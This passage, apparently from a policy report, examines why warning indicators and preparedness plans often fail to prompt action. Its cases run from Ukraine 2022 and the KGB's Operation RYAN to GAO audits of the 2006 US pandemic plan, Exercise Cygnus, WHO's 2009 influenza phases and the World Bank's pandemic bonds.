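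Allen's case suggests that a dedicated watcher is not enough. He was responsible for the indicators, read them correctly and warned officials plainly, but they had a plausible alternative explanation that friendly governments supported. The United States later abolished his post. According to The Cipher Brief's *Strategic Warning Intelligence*, the former intelligence officers John Gentry and Joseph Gordon blame the loss of such positions, along with a decline in specialised training, for weakening American strategic warning.

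### Ukraine, 2022

Russia's preparations to invade Ukraine were unusually visible. From the autumn of 2021, US agencies and commercial satellite companies tracked troops, armour and field hospitals moving towards the border. In December, US officials said Russia was planning for up to 175,000 troops. In late January, they told reporters Russia had moved blood supplies to the area. Blood doesn't keep for long and an army on exercise needs little of it, so moving blood was a better sign of an attack than moving tanks.

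American intelligence agencies also had information about Russian plans, and the Biden administration believed it. President Biden sent the CIA's director to Moscow in November 2021 to warn the Russian leadership. The administration shared intelligence with allies, published some of it, prepared sanctions, sent weapons to Ukraine and moved its embassy out of Kyiv. Russia still invaded on 24 February 2022.

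France and Germany knew about the same troops and received much of the American intelligence, but many of their officials doubted that Russia would attack on that scale because its likely losses seemed to far outweigh any gain. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, publicly played down the danger, partly to prevent panic and economic damage. The governments responded differently for reasons other than the quality of the measurements. American officials had more confidence in the evidence about Russian intentions, and some Europeans remembered the false American claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003.

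| Case | Listed and assigned | Measured | Reported | Acted on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Czechoslovakia, 1968 | Yes, by a permanent staff | Yes, for months | Capability to the government; a last warning to the president | No; Johnson had another explanation |
| October 1973 | A duty to watch but not to warn | Yes, in detail | As "war not expected" | In Israel, hours before the attack; not in Washington |
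| Kuwait, 1990 | Yes, to a warning officer | Yes, by satellite | Yes, a week ahead and with a probability | A small exercise |
| Ukraine, 2022 | Lists not established; several agencies watching | Yes, partly in public | Yes, months ahead | Yes, by the United States; more slowly elsewhere |

All four cases ended in an attack, so the table can't show how often the same kind of evidence appeared without one.

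### Why most alarms are false

Leaders who doubt a warning are sometimes being perfectly reasonable. Suppose that a set of signs appears before 80 percent of attacks and in only 5 percent of quiet months, and that the chance of an attack in any month is 1 percent. These numbers are invented, but real indicators would do well to match them. Over 10,000 months there would be 100 attacks, and the signs would appear before 80 of them. There would also be 9,900 quiet months, and the signs would appear in 495. An attack would therefore follow 80 of the 575 alarms, or about 14 percent:

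0.80 × 0.01 ÷ (0.80 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.14

Analysts using these signs would sound an alarm about once every 17 months, and six alarms in seven would be false. Over a four-year term, a president would hear two or three alarms and probably see no attack.

Ignoring them would still be a mistake. A 14 percent risk is fourteen times the usual risk, and a precaution is worth taking if the harm it would prevent is more than about seven times as large as the expense and disruption it causes. Putting extra officers on duty would easily pass that test. Calling up the reserves might not, because it disrupts the economy and an opponent may take it for preparation to strike first. This is a reason to prefer responses that start small and grow with the evidence, as Sonoma County's do.

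The result also depends heavily on the initial risk. If a political crisis had already raised the chance of an attack to 20 percent, the same signs would raise it to 80 percent. In June 1950, American analysts thought a North Korean attack unlikely, so they took the final deployments for exercises. Grabo concluded that analysts need a sound view of the general danger before they can read the late evidence correctly. But armies also move more during crises that end peacefully. If the signs appeared in 30 percent of crisis months without an attack, they would raise a 20 percent risk to only 40 percent.

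Longer lists of signs help less than one might hope, because in practice the signs are rarely independent. A second sign that was independent and just as good would raise the probability of an attack from 14 percent to about 72 percent. But one large exercise can produce recalled reservists, supply convoys and requisitioned lorries, and then seeing all three is only slightly more informative than seeing one.

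No one can estimate these numbers for real attacks with much confidence, partly because researchers tend to study failures. Wirtz also notes this bias in *The Key to Intelligence Success*.

Postponed attacks make the record look even worse, because a correct warning can seem false for months. Grabo cites a study of 162 military operations with planned dates, which found that about 44 percent started late and 5 percent early. Hitler is said to have postponed his attack on Western Europe 29 times. Colonel Hans Oster, a German officer, told the Dutch about nearly every date, and by May 1940 they had stopped believing the warnings. In the autumn of 1969 the Watch Report predicted a North Vietnamese offensive in Laos for eight weeks in a row. The committee then dropped the forecast because readers had begun to question it, although analysts still thought it was right. The forecast returned in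 mid-January, and the offensive came a month later.

Grabo concluded that analysts can often tell whether an enemy is preparing to attack but seldom when it will attack. Large movements of troops and supplies happen early and are hard to hide, while the last steps may involve little more than issuing ammunition and orders. But leaders usually want a date. Warning them once isn't enough either, because, as *On Warning* points out, a reader who has forgotten a report from weeks earlier has not really been warned.

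### Operation RYAN

The Soviet Union tracked its own list of attack indicators, a good example of how monitoring can make judgement worse. According to Cerny and Suchy's *Spies and Peaceniks*, Soviet leaders by the early 1980s feared a surprise nuclear attack and saw relations with the United States as the worst in decades. In 1981 the KGB began an operation called RYAN, from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. KGB and Soviet military intelligence officers abroad had to look for signs that the West was preparing to strike first.

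Much of the public evidence about the KGB's orders to its officers comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for British intelligence and later published some of the documents with the historian Christopher Andrew. Officers in London had to watch for lights on late at the Ministry of Defence, unusual numbers of parked cars, and changes in the movements of senior officials. They also had to monitor blood donation, including the price paid to donors. Some of this was sensible, since a government about to go to war might well work late and stockpile blood. But British donors were unpaid, so there was no price to track, and Moscow did not have a good idea of how many windows were lit on a normal night.

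The KGB's London station had to report every two weeks. According to Gordievsky, he and his colleagues didn't believe an attack was coming, but they sent alarming details because headquarters had asked for them and an officer with nothing to report might look careless. Headquarters then treated the reports as support for its fears and asked for more. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence service, thought the exercise was a waste of time but carried out his orders.

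By the earlier calculation, if officers report signs in 80 percent of quiet months and 80 percent of months before an attack, a report leaves a 1 percent risk at 1 percent. A hundred such reports would also leave it there, though they would look like a hundred pieces of evidence.

The Watch Committee reported every week, so regular reporting can't be the whole explanation. Suspicion wasn't unique to Moscow either. Patton wanted American warning officers to assume the Soviets were looking for a good moment to attack, and to treat every military exercise as a possible rehearsal. He thought this didn't lead to constant alarms because officers from several agencies had to argue over the evidence before a warning went out. The committee could also report that it saw no sign of war, as it wrongly did in October 1973. By contrast, a junior KGB officer who doubted the operation's premise had little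 to gain by admitting it.

Historians still dispute how dangerous the resulting war scare was. In November 1983 NATO commanders practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. Soviet commanders put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. In 1990 an advisory board to the American president reviewed the evidence and concluded that the United States might have inadvertently put relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger. On this view, it was lucky that Leonard Perroots, an American air force intelligence officer, advised against raising the alert level in response.

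American intelligence agencies had reached nearly the opposite view in a special estimate in May 1984. They thought Soviet leaders did not see a real danger of imminent war, and that much of their talk of war was meant to turn Western opinion against new American missiles in Europe. The historian Simon Miles also argued in 2020 that Soviet and allied intelligence services recognised Able Archer as an exercise, and that RYAN was still being set up in 1983.

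The evidence for a limited Soviet air alert is fairly strong, but the evidence that Soviet leaders came close to ordering an attack is weak. Gordievsky could describe the orders that reached London but did not directly observe the Politburo's deliberations. It is also unclear how much of the alert was due to RYAN's reports and how much to the ordinary military practice of watching a large NATO exercise closely. The sceptics who doubt that war was near probably have the better case. Still, RYAN produced false signs of an attack on demand, which could have done far more harm in a worse crisis.

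### Do indicator lists improve judgement?

The people who worked with indicators generally believed in them. Patton thought the American system had reduced the number of alarmist scares. The 1975 memo reports that officers who had taken part in the Watch Committee wanted a similar body to continue, because it forced agencies to keep considering a possible attack. Proctor (2024) identified seven principles of good warning from the literature and from practitioners' impressions. This is useful testimony about how warning works, but it can't show whether analysts forecast better with a list of indicators than without one.

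There is little independent evidence. American agencies teach indicator lists as one of the "structured analytic techniques", step-by-step methods meant to make reasoning more careful and easier to check. In a 2016 study for the research organisation RAND, Artner, Girven and Bruce found that the agencies did not systematically evaluate these techniques. In a small pilot, the reports that used them generally considered a broader range of outcomes. That may be a benefit, but it does not show that the reports were more accurate, and careful analysts may have been more likely to use the techniques.

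One controlled experiment on a related technique had discouraging results. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) tested the "analysis of competing hypotheses", in which analysts score each piece of evidence against every possible explanation. They randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the technique or not on a problem with known correct probabilities. Those who had learned it didn't follow all of its steps. The evidence that it reduced bias was mixed, and it may have made judgements less consistent and less accurate. An indicator list is simpler and might do better, but the experiment is a good reason not to assume that a structured method helps just because it looks rigorous.

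Research in medicine and psychology is more encouraging, at least for lists scored by a fixed rule. Grove and colleagues (2000) combined 136 comparisons between expert judgement and mechanical formulas, and found the formulas about 10 percent more accurate on average. But researchers in those fields can set the weights using hundreds of patients whose outcomes they know. Surprise attacks are rare, each one is different, and the attacker tries to hide the signs. Patton's colleagues therefore had reason to hesitate over the machine that would give a temperature reading, although nobody has shown that their own unaided judgement was any better.

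## Were pandemic plans and exercises followed up?

Most lists that pandemic planners publish contain preparedness tasks, such as writing guidance or working out how hospitals would cope, rather than signs of an outbreak. The main exceptions, such as the World Health Organization's pandemic phases and a 2016 White House playbook, link signs of an outbreak to a response. The next section covers them.

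Task lists are still a useful test of follow-up because a government controls its own tasks, doesn't have to guess at an enemy's intentions, and can ask its auditors to check the work. If follow-up fails under these conditions, it is unlikely to be easy elsewhere.

### The American plan of 2006

In May 2006 the Homeland Security Council, a White House body, published a plan for an influenza pandemic with 324 action items: 144 on preparedness and communication, 86 on surveillance and detection, and 94 on the response. Even the surveillance items were mostly tasks to complete rather than indicators to monitor. For example, the Defense Department was to prioritize research on tests that identify pathogens quickly.

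The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress. Its *Influenza Pandemic* (2009) describes more follow-up than any of the technology programmes had. Officials from the agencies met weekly until spring 2008 and every two weeks after that. Agencies submitted progress summaries, and the council published reports after six months, one year and two years. In October 2008 the council reported that about 75 percent of the items were complete.

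Nearly all the items had a "measure of performance", which the council used to decide whether an item was complete. GAO drew a random sample of 60 items from the 286 that six large agencies were mainly responsible for. The council had marked 49 of the 60 as complete and 3 as in progress, and had given no status for the other 8. GAO found that the measure covered the whole task for 23 of the 49 items marked complete, but only part of it for the other 26.

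The auditors also checked whether the council's progress summaries explained how agencies had met the measures. The summaries explained this fully for 22 of the 49 items, partly for 18, and not at all for 9. The table shows three items that the council had marked as complete.

| What the plan asked for | How the council would measure it | What GAO found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assess what military help with transport and borders civilian authorities might request, and write a contingency plan | A plan that covers emergency transport and border support | The measure left out the assessment |
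| Support private companies with education, exercises, training and information | Exercises with private partners in every state and territory | The measure left out everything except exercises, and the progress summary did not say whether every state had held one |
| Develop a pandemic exercise for police and public safety officials and distribute it nationwide within four months | The percentage of police and public safety agencies that had received it | The summary gave no percentage and said work on the exercises was continuing |

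The police exercise is the clearest failure of the three. Its measure was a percentage with no target (in this report's terms, an indicator without a threshold), so any result would have satisfied it. The council marked the item as complete without publishing the percentage.

GAO concluded from these findings only that the real status of some items was hard to tell, which doesn't prove that agencies neglected the work. It also warned against applying its sample results to the whole plan. Some summaries described work that the measures had left out, and agencies told the auditors that they had kept working on 27 of the 49 items after the council marked them complete. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) argued that preparedness is a continuous process, and GAO agreed. But if work on a "complete" item continues, a reader of the progress reports can't tell how much remains.

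Eleven of the 49 items had measures that the responsible agencies could not meet by themselves. For instance, the State Department had to encourage other countries to report influenza cases quickly, but the measure required all high-risk countries to cooperate actively. The council marked the item as complete without explanation.

Nobody in the federal government monitored the 17 items meant for states, local governments and other outside bodies. White House officials told GAO that they could not assess progress because they had no power to order anyone to carry out the items. That is a weak excuse, since an agency can monitor things it doesn't control, as the Weather Service does with rivers. HHS had led a review of the states' pandemic plans and found major gaps in areas the 17 items covered, including mass vaccination. The council left those findings out of its progress reports, although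 the plan expected states and local communities to provide most of the response.

GAO also found that the plan didn't describe the circumstances in which agencies should carry out the response items, or the information they would need to decide. HHS objected that influenza viruses vary too much for fixed trigger points. GAO accepted the need for flexibility but still wanted the plan to discuss the kinds of circumstances that would call for each response.

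The 75 percent figure also counted every finished item equally, whether it was a leaflet or a vaccine. *Influenza Pandemic* (Steinhardt 2009), testimony to Congress by the GAO director responsible for this work, pointed out that the plan set no priorities among its 324 items and did not say what they would cost.

In its audit, GAO recommended that the White House monitor the items meant for outside bodies, identify the information needed to start the response items, and write measures that matched the tasks. GAO later closed all three recommendations as "not implemented", after White House staff said in April 2011 that they didn't plan to update the strategy or the plan. Agencies did follow some of GAO's other advice on pandemics, however, and by July 2009 they had acted on 13 of its 24 recommendations.

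Even before the audit, in February 2009, another GAO report in the series, also titled *Influenza Pandemic* (2009), noted that national priorities were shifting because no pandemic had come and the financial crisis was more pressing. The H1N1 "swine flu" pandemic began that spring.

### Exercise Cygnus

The British government tested its plans in October 2016 with Exercise Cygnus, a three-day simulation of a severe influenza pandemic. According to the government's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2017), more than 950 people took part, including staff from 13 government departments, the health service and six prisons. The exercise produced four broad conclusions and 22 detailed lessons.

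At first the government organised the follow-up quite well. In March 2017, at a ministerial committee's request, it set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board led by officials from the Cabinet Office and the Department of Health. The board had a written work plan and a deadline of early 2018, and it reported to the committee through two ministers. Few of the foresight programmes had any of these arrangements.

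The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) published the government's tracker of the 22 lessons as they stood in June 2020, more than three years after the exercise. Officials judged that they had fully addressed eight lessons and partly addressed six, and were still working on the other eight. The tracker names the owner of nearly every lesson.

| Lesson | Owner | Status in June 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consider how hospitals would handle a surge of patients | Health department and NHS England | Complete |
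| Study the effect of school closures on society | Department for Education | Ongoing, although a clause allowing closures was ready |
| Examine whether social care could expand its buildings and staff | Health department | Second year of work paused |
| Review the capacity to manage excess deaths | Seven departments and offices | Ongoing, with a framework in draft |
| Plan nationally for putting local pandemic plans into operation | "All" | Ongoing |

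When a lesson's owner is listed as "All", no one is clearly responsible for it. The lesson on excess deaths was better organised, because one of its seven owners, the Cabinet Office's Civil Contingencies Secretariat, was to coordinate the others. But that work was unfinished too, so naming a coordinator was not enough to get it done.

Some of the "complete" entries have the same problem that GAO had found in Washington. The lesson on hospitals asked only for "further work" to consider the arrangements, so officials could mark it as complete after writing internal briefing papers, even though NHS England was still developing the guidance that hospitals would use. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024) lists surge planning for health and social care among the board's unfinished work.

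Ministers gave Parliament and the public a much more favourable account. In a House of Lords debate on 9 June 2020, recorded in Hansard's *Exercise Cygnus* (2020), Lord Harries noted that the health secretary, Matt Hancock, had said in May that officials had assured him the government had implemented every recommendation. Lord Bethell, a junior health minister, told peers that the government had accepted all the recommendations and "taken on board" their contents (Hansard, 2020). The tracker contradicts the assurance Hancock described but not Lord Bethell's wording, since a government can accept a recommendation without carrying it out.

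### Why the work stopped

The usual explanation is Brexit. From late 2018 the government moved staff to Operation Yellowhammer, its planning for leaving the European Union without a deal. The Readiness Board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019. In January 2019 the Civil Contingencies Secretariat paused everything except the no-deal preparations and a few essential activities. The tracker lists Yellowhammer as the reason several pieces of work were paused, including those on social care and on an overall plan for running the response.

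But the programme was in trouble before then. The ministers' committee that had asked for the board did not meet after February 2017. That August the head of the secretariat warned that the health department had not committed enough staff and money. By April 2018 the original deadline had passed, and ministers promised another update in early 2019. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that the board would have missed its deadline even without Yellowhammer.

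Some tasks also depended on others. Welsh officials seem to have held back their own work while waiting for the British board to update the national influenza strategy, which dated from 2011. According to the tracker, the board could not update the strategy until it had finished all its other work, much of which was on hold. Scotland did somewhat better, with 8 of the 22 recommendations incomplete when Covid-19 arrived, but its board also stopped meeting for several months.

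Moving staff to Yellowhammer wasn't unreasonable, since a no-deal exit had a date and a pandemic did not. Two former ministers, Oliver Dowden and Michael Gove, argued that the operation had even helped with Covid-19, because the government recruited about 15,000 extra staff it could redeploy, learned more about supply chains and built up stocks of critical medicines. But the Cabinet Office routinely set work aside for emergencies. It had done so for at least 32 of them since 2009, so a programme that could proceed only in quiet years was unlikely to finish on time.

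Worse, few people with power noticed that the programme had stalled. Hancock told the inquiry he had found the board's existence reassuring, because it was "a resourced structure to make it happen". But the ministers' committee was gone and the board was not meeting, so the structure was mostly inactive. Unlike the technology programmes, which lapsed largely because nobody was responsible for them, the Cygnus programme had people in charge. But they had other jobs, and nobody senior regularly asked them about it.

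Finishing all 22 lessons would have helped in 2020, though probably less than critics of the government sometimes suggest, because following up a list doesn't prepare a government for dangers the list omits. Officials had completed a draft influenza bill, which became the first version of the Coronavirus Act, and more work on social care might have saved lives. But participants in Cygnus had no chance to practise stopping the virus from spreading, and no British exercise before Covid-19 rehearsed mass testing, mass contact tracing or a lockdown. The board's work plan also left out some ideas that ministers had raised in February 2017, including restrictions on the movement of non-essential workers.

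The inquiry recommended that governments publish a report within three months of every civil emergency exercise and, within six months, an action plan listing who will do what. If such a plan had been public, an outsider could have noticed the missed deadline in 2018.

### Crimson Contagion

Crimson Contagion took place too soon before Covid-19 to be a fair test of follow-up. HHS ran the main exercise from 13 to 16 August 2019. It simulated a global outbreak of a new strain of bird flu that spread quickly between people. Nineteen federal departments and agencies took part, along with 12 states, 74 local health departments and coalitions, 87 hospitals and the White House National Security Council.

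HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) concluded that the department was supposed to lead the response to a pandemic but had no way to assign tasks to other departments. It would need more than $10 billion in new funding as soon as a dangerous strain appeared. The United States could not make enough vaccines, masks, needles or protective equipment, and would not be able to import enough during a pandemic. States were unsure which channels to use to exchange information with federal agencies, and they had trouble requesting supplies because there was no standard, well-understood process. Differences in the timing of school closures also caused confusion.

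Officials had HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise Draft After-Action Report* (2019) by October. In a letter dated 9 December, Robert Kadlec, the official in charge, asked participants to agree on solutions and write them into their plans. The final report is dated January 2020, when Covid-19 was already spreading. A government could not have built mask factories in that time, but it might have settled which department was in charge.

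HHS restricted the report to people who needed to know its contents and released it only in September 2020, after a freedom of information request. One web search found no public tracker of what officials did about the findings. This is weak evidence that nobody tracked them, and an internal tracker may well exist.

The evidence on American exercises as a group is better. GAO's *Biodefense* (2021) counted 74 exercises on biological threats between 2009 and 2019 that involved more than one federal agency. The agencies did not routinely work together to monitor the results and identify recurring problems. GAO staff identified more than 500 separate findings in 19 reports on exercises and real outbreaks. Each agency may have followed up its own findings, but nobody was responsible for identifying weaknesses that several agencies had reported.

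GAO addressed 16 recommendations to four departments, asking them to work through a joint committee to set priorities for exercises and monitor the results. It later closed all 16 as "no longer valid". A new national strategy in 2022 had abolished the committee, and its responsibilities had not passed to any other body, which left the departments without the authority to do what GAO had asked. The White House took over leadership of biodefence, so somebody may now be doing this work.

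Applied to these three cases, the five stages look like this:

| Case | Listed | Assigned | Measured | Reported | Acted on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US plan, 2006 | 324 tasks | Yes, but nobody watched the 17 for outside bodies | Three progress reports, often with partial measures | To the White House and the public | Many tasks done, but how many is unclear |
| Cygnus, 2016 | 22 lessons | Yes, in one case to "All" | Yes, by officials | To a board that did not meet for a year | 8 of 22 fully addressed by June 2020 |
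| Crimson Contagion, 2019 | Detailed findings | Not established | No public record found | To participants and officials | Not established |

### Two standing monitors

After an exercise ends, interest in its lessons tends to fade. A permanent monitor might avoid this, and two were in place just before Covid-19.

The World Health Organization and the World Bank set up the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board in 2018 as an independent group of political leaders and health experts. Its first report, *A World at Risk* (September 2019), warned of a fast-moving pandemic caused by a lethal respiratory pathogen. The Board called for seven actions by governments and international bodies, with progress indicators to be met by September 2020. One indicator was that the United Nations hold at least two system-wide exercises. The indicators were again preparedness tasks, and the Board could not make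 anyone carry them out.

The Board returned to the subject on time in its second report, *A World in Disorder* (2020), which described a collective failure to take pandemic preparedness seriously. This was good follow-up by the standards of foresight projects, but it had little chance to change anything because the pandemic began within months of the first report.

The Global Health Security Index scores countries on subjects such as laboratories, disease surveillance and the health system. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the first edition in October 2019 with the Economist Intelligence Unit. Their researchers answered 140 questions about each of 195 countries from public information. The United States came first with 83.5 points out of 100 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9. Both countries then suffered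 badly from Covid-19, and researchers began to question whether the scores were meaningful.

Abbey and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses among Organization for Economic Cooperation and Development countries*, found that the Index's rankings were a poor guide to how well these mostly rich countries handled the early pandemic. A much larger study, *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (2022) by the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators, covered 177 countries up to September 2021. It found no meaningful link between Index scores and either infection rates or the proportion of infected people who died. Countries where people trusted the government and one another tended to have fewer infections.

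One of the two main replies from the Index's defenders is that the United States had strong capabilities and failed to use them well. Nuzzo, Bell and Cameron, who had all worked on the Index, argued this in *Suboptimal US Response to COVID-19 Despite Robust Capabilities and Resources* (2020). Their argument is plausible, and it fits Ikani's distinction between producing a warning and having leaders accept it. It also makes the Index hard to test, because its defenders could explain any bad result in a high-scoring country the same way.

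The other reply is that countries with good laboratories and registries record more of their Covid-19 deaths, and that rich countries have more old people, who were much more likely to die. Either could make well-prepared countries look worse than they were. Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023) adjusted for both in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19 excess mortality standardised for under-reporting and age structure*. Using estimates of excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal times, they found that countries with higher scores on the index tended to have lower mortality.

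This is a serious answer to the simpler comparisons, even though some of the researchers had helped to produce the Index. It doesn't fully answer the 2022 study, which also allowed for under-reporting and the effect of age on the risk of death. The two studies measured different outcomes and made different adjustments, so the disagreement remains open. The Index may well capture something that helps countries in general, but its 2019 ranking was a poor guide to which rich countries would cope best with Covid-19.

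## Did the triggers in pandemic plans set off a response?

Some planners tied a response to the signs of an outbreak, rather than only listing tasks. The World Health Organization (WHO) based its highest influenza alert on how far a virus had spread. The White House gave officials a set of questions to work through as an outbreak grew. The World Bank sold bonds whose buyers would lose money if cases and deaths passed certain levels. A pandemic tested WHO's rule within weeks of its publication, and Covid-19 tested the other two.

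### WHO's influenza phases in 2009

WHO's *Pandemic influenza preparedness and response* (2009) divides the approach of a pandemic into six phases. WHO had revised them to rest on "observable phenomena", according to the chapter that defines them, *The WHO pandemic phases*. Governments were to prepare during phases 1 to 3 and respond during phases 4 to 6. The last three had these definitions:

- Phase 4: a new influenza virus of animal origin spreads between people well enough to cause outbreaks in a community.
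- Phase 5: the virus causes sustained community outbreaks in at least two countries in one of WHO's six regions.
- Phase 6: the virus also causes them in at least one country in another region.

Phase 6 meant a pandemic, and its definition did not include severity, so a mild virus could meet it as easily as one like the 1918 strain.

After H1N1 swine flu appeared, WHO moved to phase 4 on 27 April 2009 and to phase 5 two days later. In May, Britain, Japan and several other countries urged WHO to consider severity before going further, so even a rule based on observable facts left room for argument. WHO declared phase 6 on 11 June, six weeks after phase 5, by which time 74 countries had reported nearly 30,000 cases. In *What is phase 6?* (2009), updated the same day, WHO judged the pandemic's severity to be moderate. Most people were recovering without medical care, and national levels of severe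 illness looked similar to those of ordinary flu seasons.

Many governments had written their plans for H5N1 bird flu, which had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. Several European countries also had contracts with vaccine makers that took effect at phase 6. The declaration therefore set off a response, including large vaccine orders. Demand was much lower than expected, and some governments cancelled orders or gave doses away. Officials had listed, assigned, measured, reported and acted on this indicator, but it measured only spread, and governments had written the plans attached to it for a virus that was also severe.

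In June 2010 the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly accused health authorities, including WHO, of wasting public money and causing unjustified fear. An investigation in the *BMJ*, a medical journal, reported that some experts who had helped write WHO's influenza guidance had also taken money from drug companies. Other critics noticed that in May 2009 WHO had removed a reference to "enormous numbers of deaths" from a description of pandemics on its website, and suspected that it had loosened its definition. WHO replied that severity had never been part of its formal definition. Its director-general, Margaret Chan, denied that commercial interests had influenced her decisions.

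An independent committee led by Harvey Fineberg, an American public health expert, reviewed the episode. Its report, which WHO published in 2011, found no evidence of wrongdoing. But it criticised the phases as needlessly complicated, and it faulted WHO for lacking a consistent measure of severity and for keeping its emergency advisers' names secret during the pandemic.

WHO had a reasonable case for using spread as the trigger. Doctors can establish that a virus has reached a second region well before they know what proportion of patients it kills. A new vaccine takes about six months to produce, so a government that waited for a firm estimate of severity would get its vaccine too late. Later research also showed that the pandemic was not harmless, estimating that it killed between about 150,000 and 575,000 people in its first year, most of them under 65. The weakness was that contracts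 and national plans tied one large response to a single threshold. Governments could have ordered vaccine at phase 6 and delayed more disruptive measures until they knew more about severity.

WHO went further in 2013, when it replaced the six phases with four broader ones and told countries to base their actions on their own assessment of the risk. The change makes a mild virus less likely to set off a plan meant for a severe one, but it also removes a global rule that put pressure on reluctant governments to act.

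Five years after the pandemic, WHO had put some of the review's other recommendations into its work plans, according to CIDRAP's *Fineberg*, an article from a University of Minnesota research centre. But Fineberg knew of no steps towards an emergency fund for WHO, which the review had also recommended. WHO set one up in 2015, after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa.

### The White House playbook

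The Ebola epidemic also prompted the National Security Council, the president's foreign and security policy staff, to write a guide for future outbreaks. The *Playbook for early response to high-consequence emerging infectious disease threats*, finished in 2016, lists questions for officials to ask, agencies that could answer them, and decisions that might need senior attention. It also has a dashboard for assessing risk, with separate parts for outbreaks abroad and at home.

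On protective equipment, for example, officials had to ask whether health workers had enough. If they did not, officials had to decide whether to release equipment from the national stockpile. If they did, officials had to ask what triggers would show that supplies were running out. The playbook therefore told officials that they needed a trigger but left them to choose one during an outbreak. One argument for this is that the same guide had to work for Ebola, influenza and new coronaviruses. HHS had defended the 2006 influenza plan in much the same way.

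Politico published the playbook in March 2020. Former officials told its reporters that Trump's staff had learned of the document in 2017, but that it never went through the process for becoming the new administration's policy. In 2018 the National Security Council merged its global health security office into a larger directorate. Neither Politico's reporting nor the administration's public replies described anyone working through the playbook's questions in January or February 2020.

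A National Security Council official told Politico that the playbook was dated and that newer biodefence policies had superseded it. In May, the White House press secretary, Kayleigh McEnany, dismissed it as a thin packet of paper. She said that a 2018 pandemic crisis plan and the report on the Crimson Contagion exercise had replaced it, and that both were more detailed.

This account is partly convincing. Administrations often replace their predecessors' plans, and in March 2020 officials did adapt the 2018 plan for Covid-19. But the Crimson Contagion report described what had gone wrong in an exercise, so it could not replace a plan.

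Following the older document probably wouldn't have changed much. The government made some early decisions without it, including declaring a public health emergency on 31 January and barring most foreign travellers who had recently been in China. One of the playbook's questions was whether testing was keeping up, but officials already knew in February 2020 that it wasn't, because the first test kits from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention were faulty. The playbook might have brought that problem to senior officials sooner, but it set no level of testing at which they had to act.

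### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

The World Bank had a far more exact rule for its Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility, which it launched in 2016 because donors had been slow to pay for the Ebola response. The Bank's web page *Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility* describes the aim as helping to "prevent disease outbreaks from becoming pandemics".

The Facility had a cash fund that a committee could spend at its discretion, and insurance worth up to $425 million, made up of $320 million in bonds and $105 million in similar contracts called swaps. Investors who bought the bonds in 2017 received high interest for up to three years. If an outbreak met every condition in the contract, the Facility would give some or all of the investors' money to poor countries. Otherwise the investors would get it back.

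The insurance was first tested by Ebola. By December 2018, an outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo had killed more than 250 people, enough for a first payment of $45 million if the other conditions had been met. One of these was at least 20 deaths in a second country. According to *IBRD CAR 111-112*, a record of the bonds kept by the trade publication Artemis, the disease had spread to Uganda by June 2019. Only a few people died there, so the insurance paid nothing, although the outbreak eventually killed almost 2,300 people in Congo. The cash fund paid $61.4 million towards this outbreak and a smaller one earlier in 2018. The committee could take Congo's need for help into account, whereas the insurance depended only on the conditions in the contract.

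Covid-19 met the conditions, but slowly. The table draws mainly on the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) and Artemis' *Coronavirus outbreak meets another pandemic cat bond trigger condition*. "Eligible countries" are those that can borrow from the World Bank, including China.

| Condition for a coronavirus | When Covid-19 met it in 2020 |
| --- | --- |
| At least 250 cases in a rolling count | By 25 February at the latest, when WHO had confirmed 80,239 |
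| At least 250 deaths in eligible countries, or 2,500 for the safer class of bonds | By 25 February at the latest, when WHO had confirmed 2,700 worldwide, nearly all in China |
| Confirmed cases above 20 percent of all cases | No separate date reported |
| At least 20 deaths in each of two or more countries | About 27 February, when Iran reported 26, although the contract relied on WHO's count |
| At least 12 weeks since the outbreak began | 23 March, counting from 31 December 2019 |
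| Exponential growth of cases in eligible countries | 31 March, confirmed in a report dated 16 April |

The last condition caused a further delay. AIR Worldwide, a risk modelling company, had to decide whether cases were growing fast enough, using a rolling 12-week period and two further weeks of data. Its first report, on 9 April, concluded that they were not. Artemis' *World Bank pandemic cat bonds & swaps not triggered for payout yet* explains that the decline in China had outweighed the growth in other eligible countries. Cases were then rising rapidly in Iran, Brazil, Turkey and Russia. The condition was supposed to detect a worsening pandemic, but it failed to do so for a week because the first country hit was recovering.

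AIR's second report found that growth had met the test from 31 March. The insurance then paid its maximum for a coronavirus. Investors lost all $150 million in the riskier class of bonds and swaps, but only 16.67 percent of the $275 million in the safer class:

$150 million + (0.1667 × $275 million) ≈ $195.84 million

On 27 April, nearly 17 weeks after the outbreak's official start, the Facility's committee divided the money among 64 countries, in grants of $1 million to $15 million. All of it had been transferred by the end of September.

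### Was the design or the aim at fault?

The World Bank has pointed out that the insurance paid out while the pandemic was still at an early stage in the countries it was meant to help. When the last condition was met, the world's poorest countries had reported only 4,653 cases, 0.62 percent of the global total. That is a fair point if the aim was to help them cope with a pandemic. But Meenan notes in *The future of pandemic financing* that these cases came from 59 countries, so there were much earlier signs of a crisis in many places at once. A low count is also weak evidence of little disease in a country that can't test many people.

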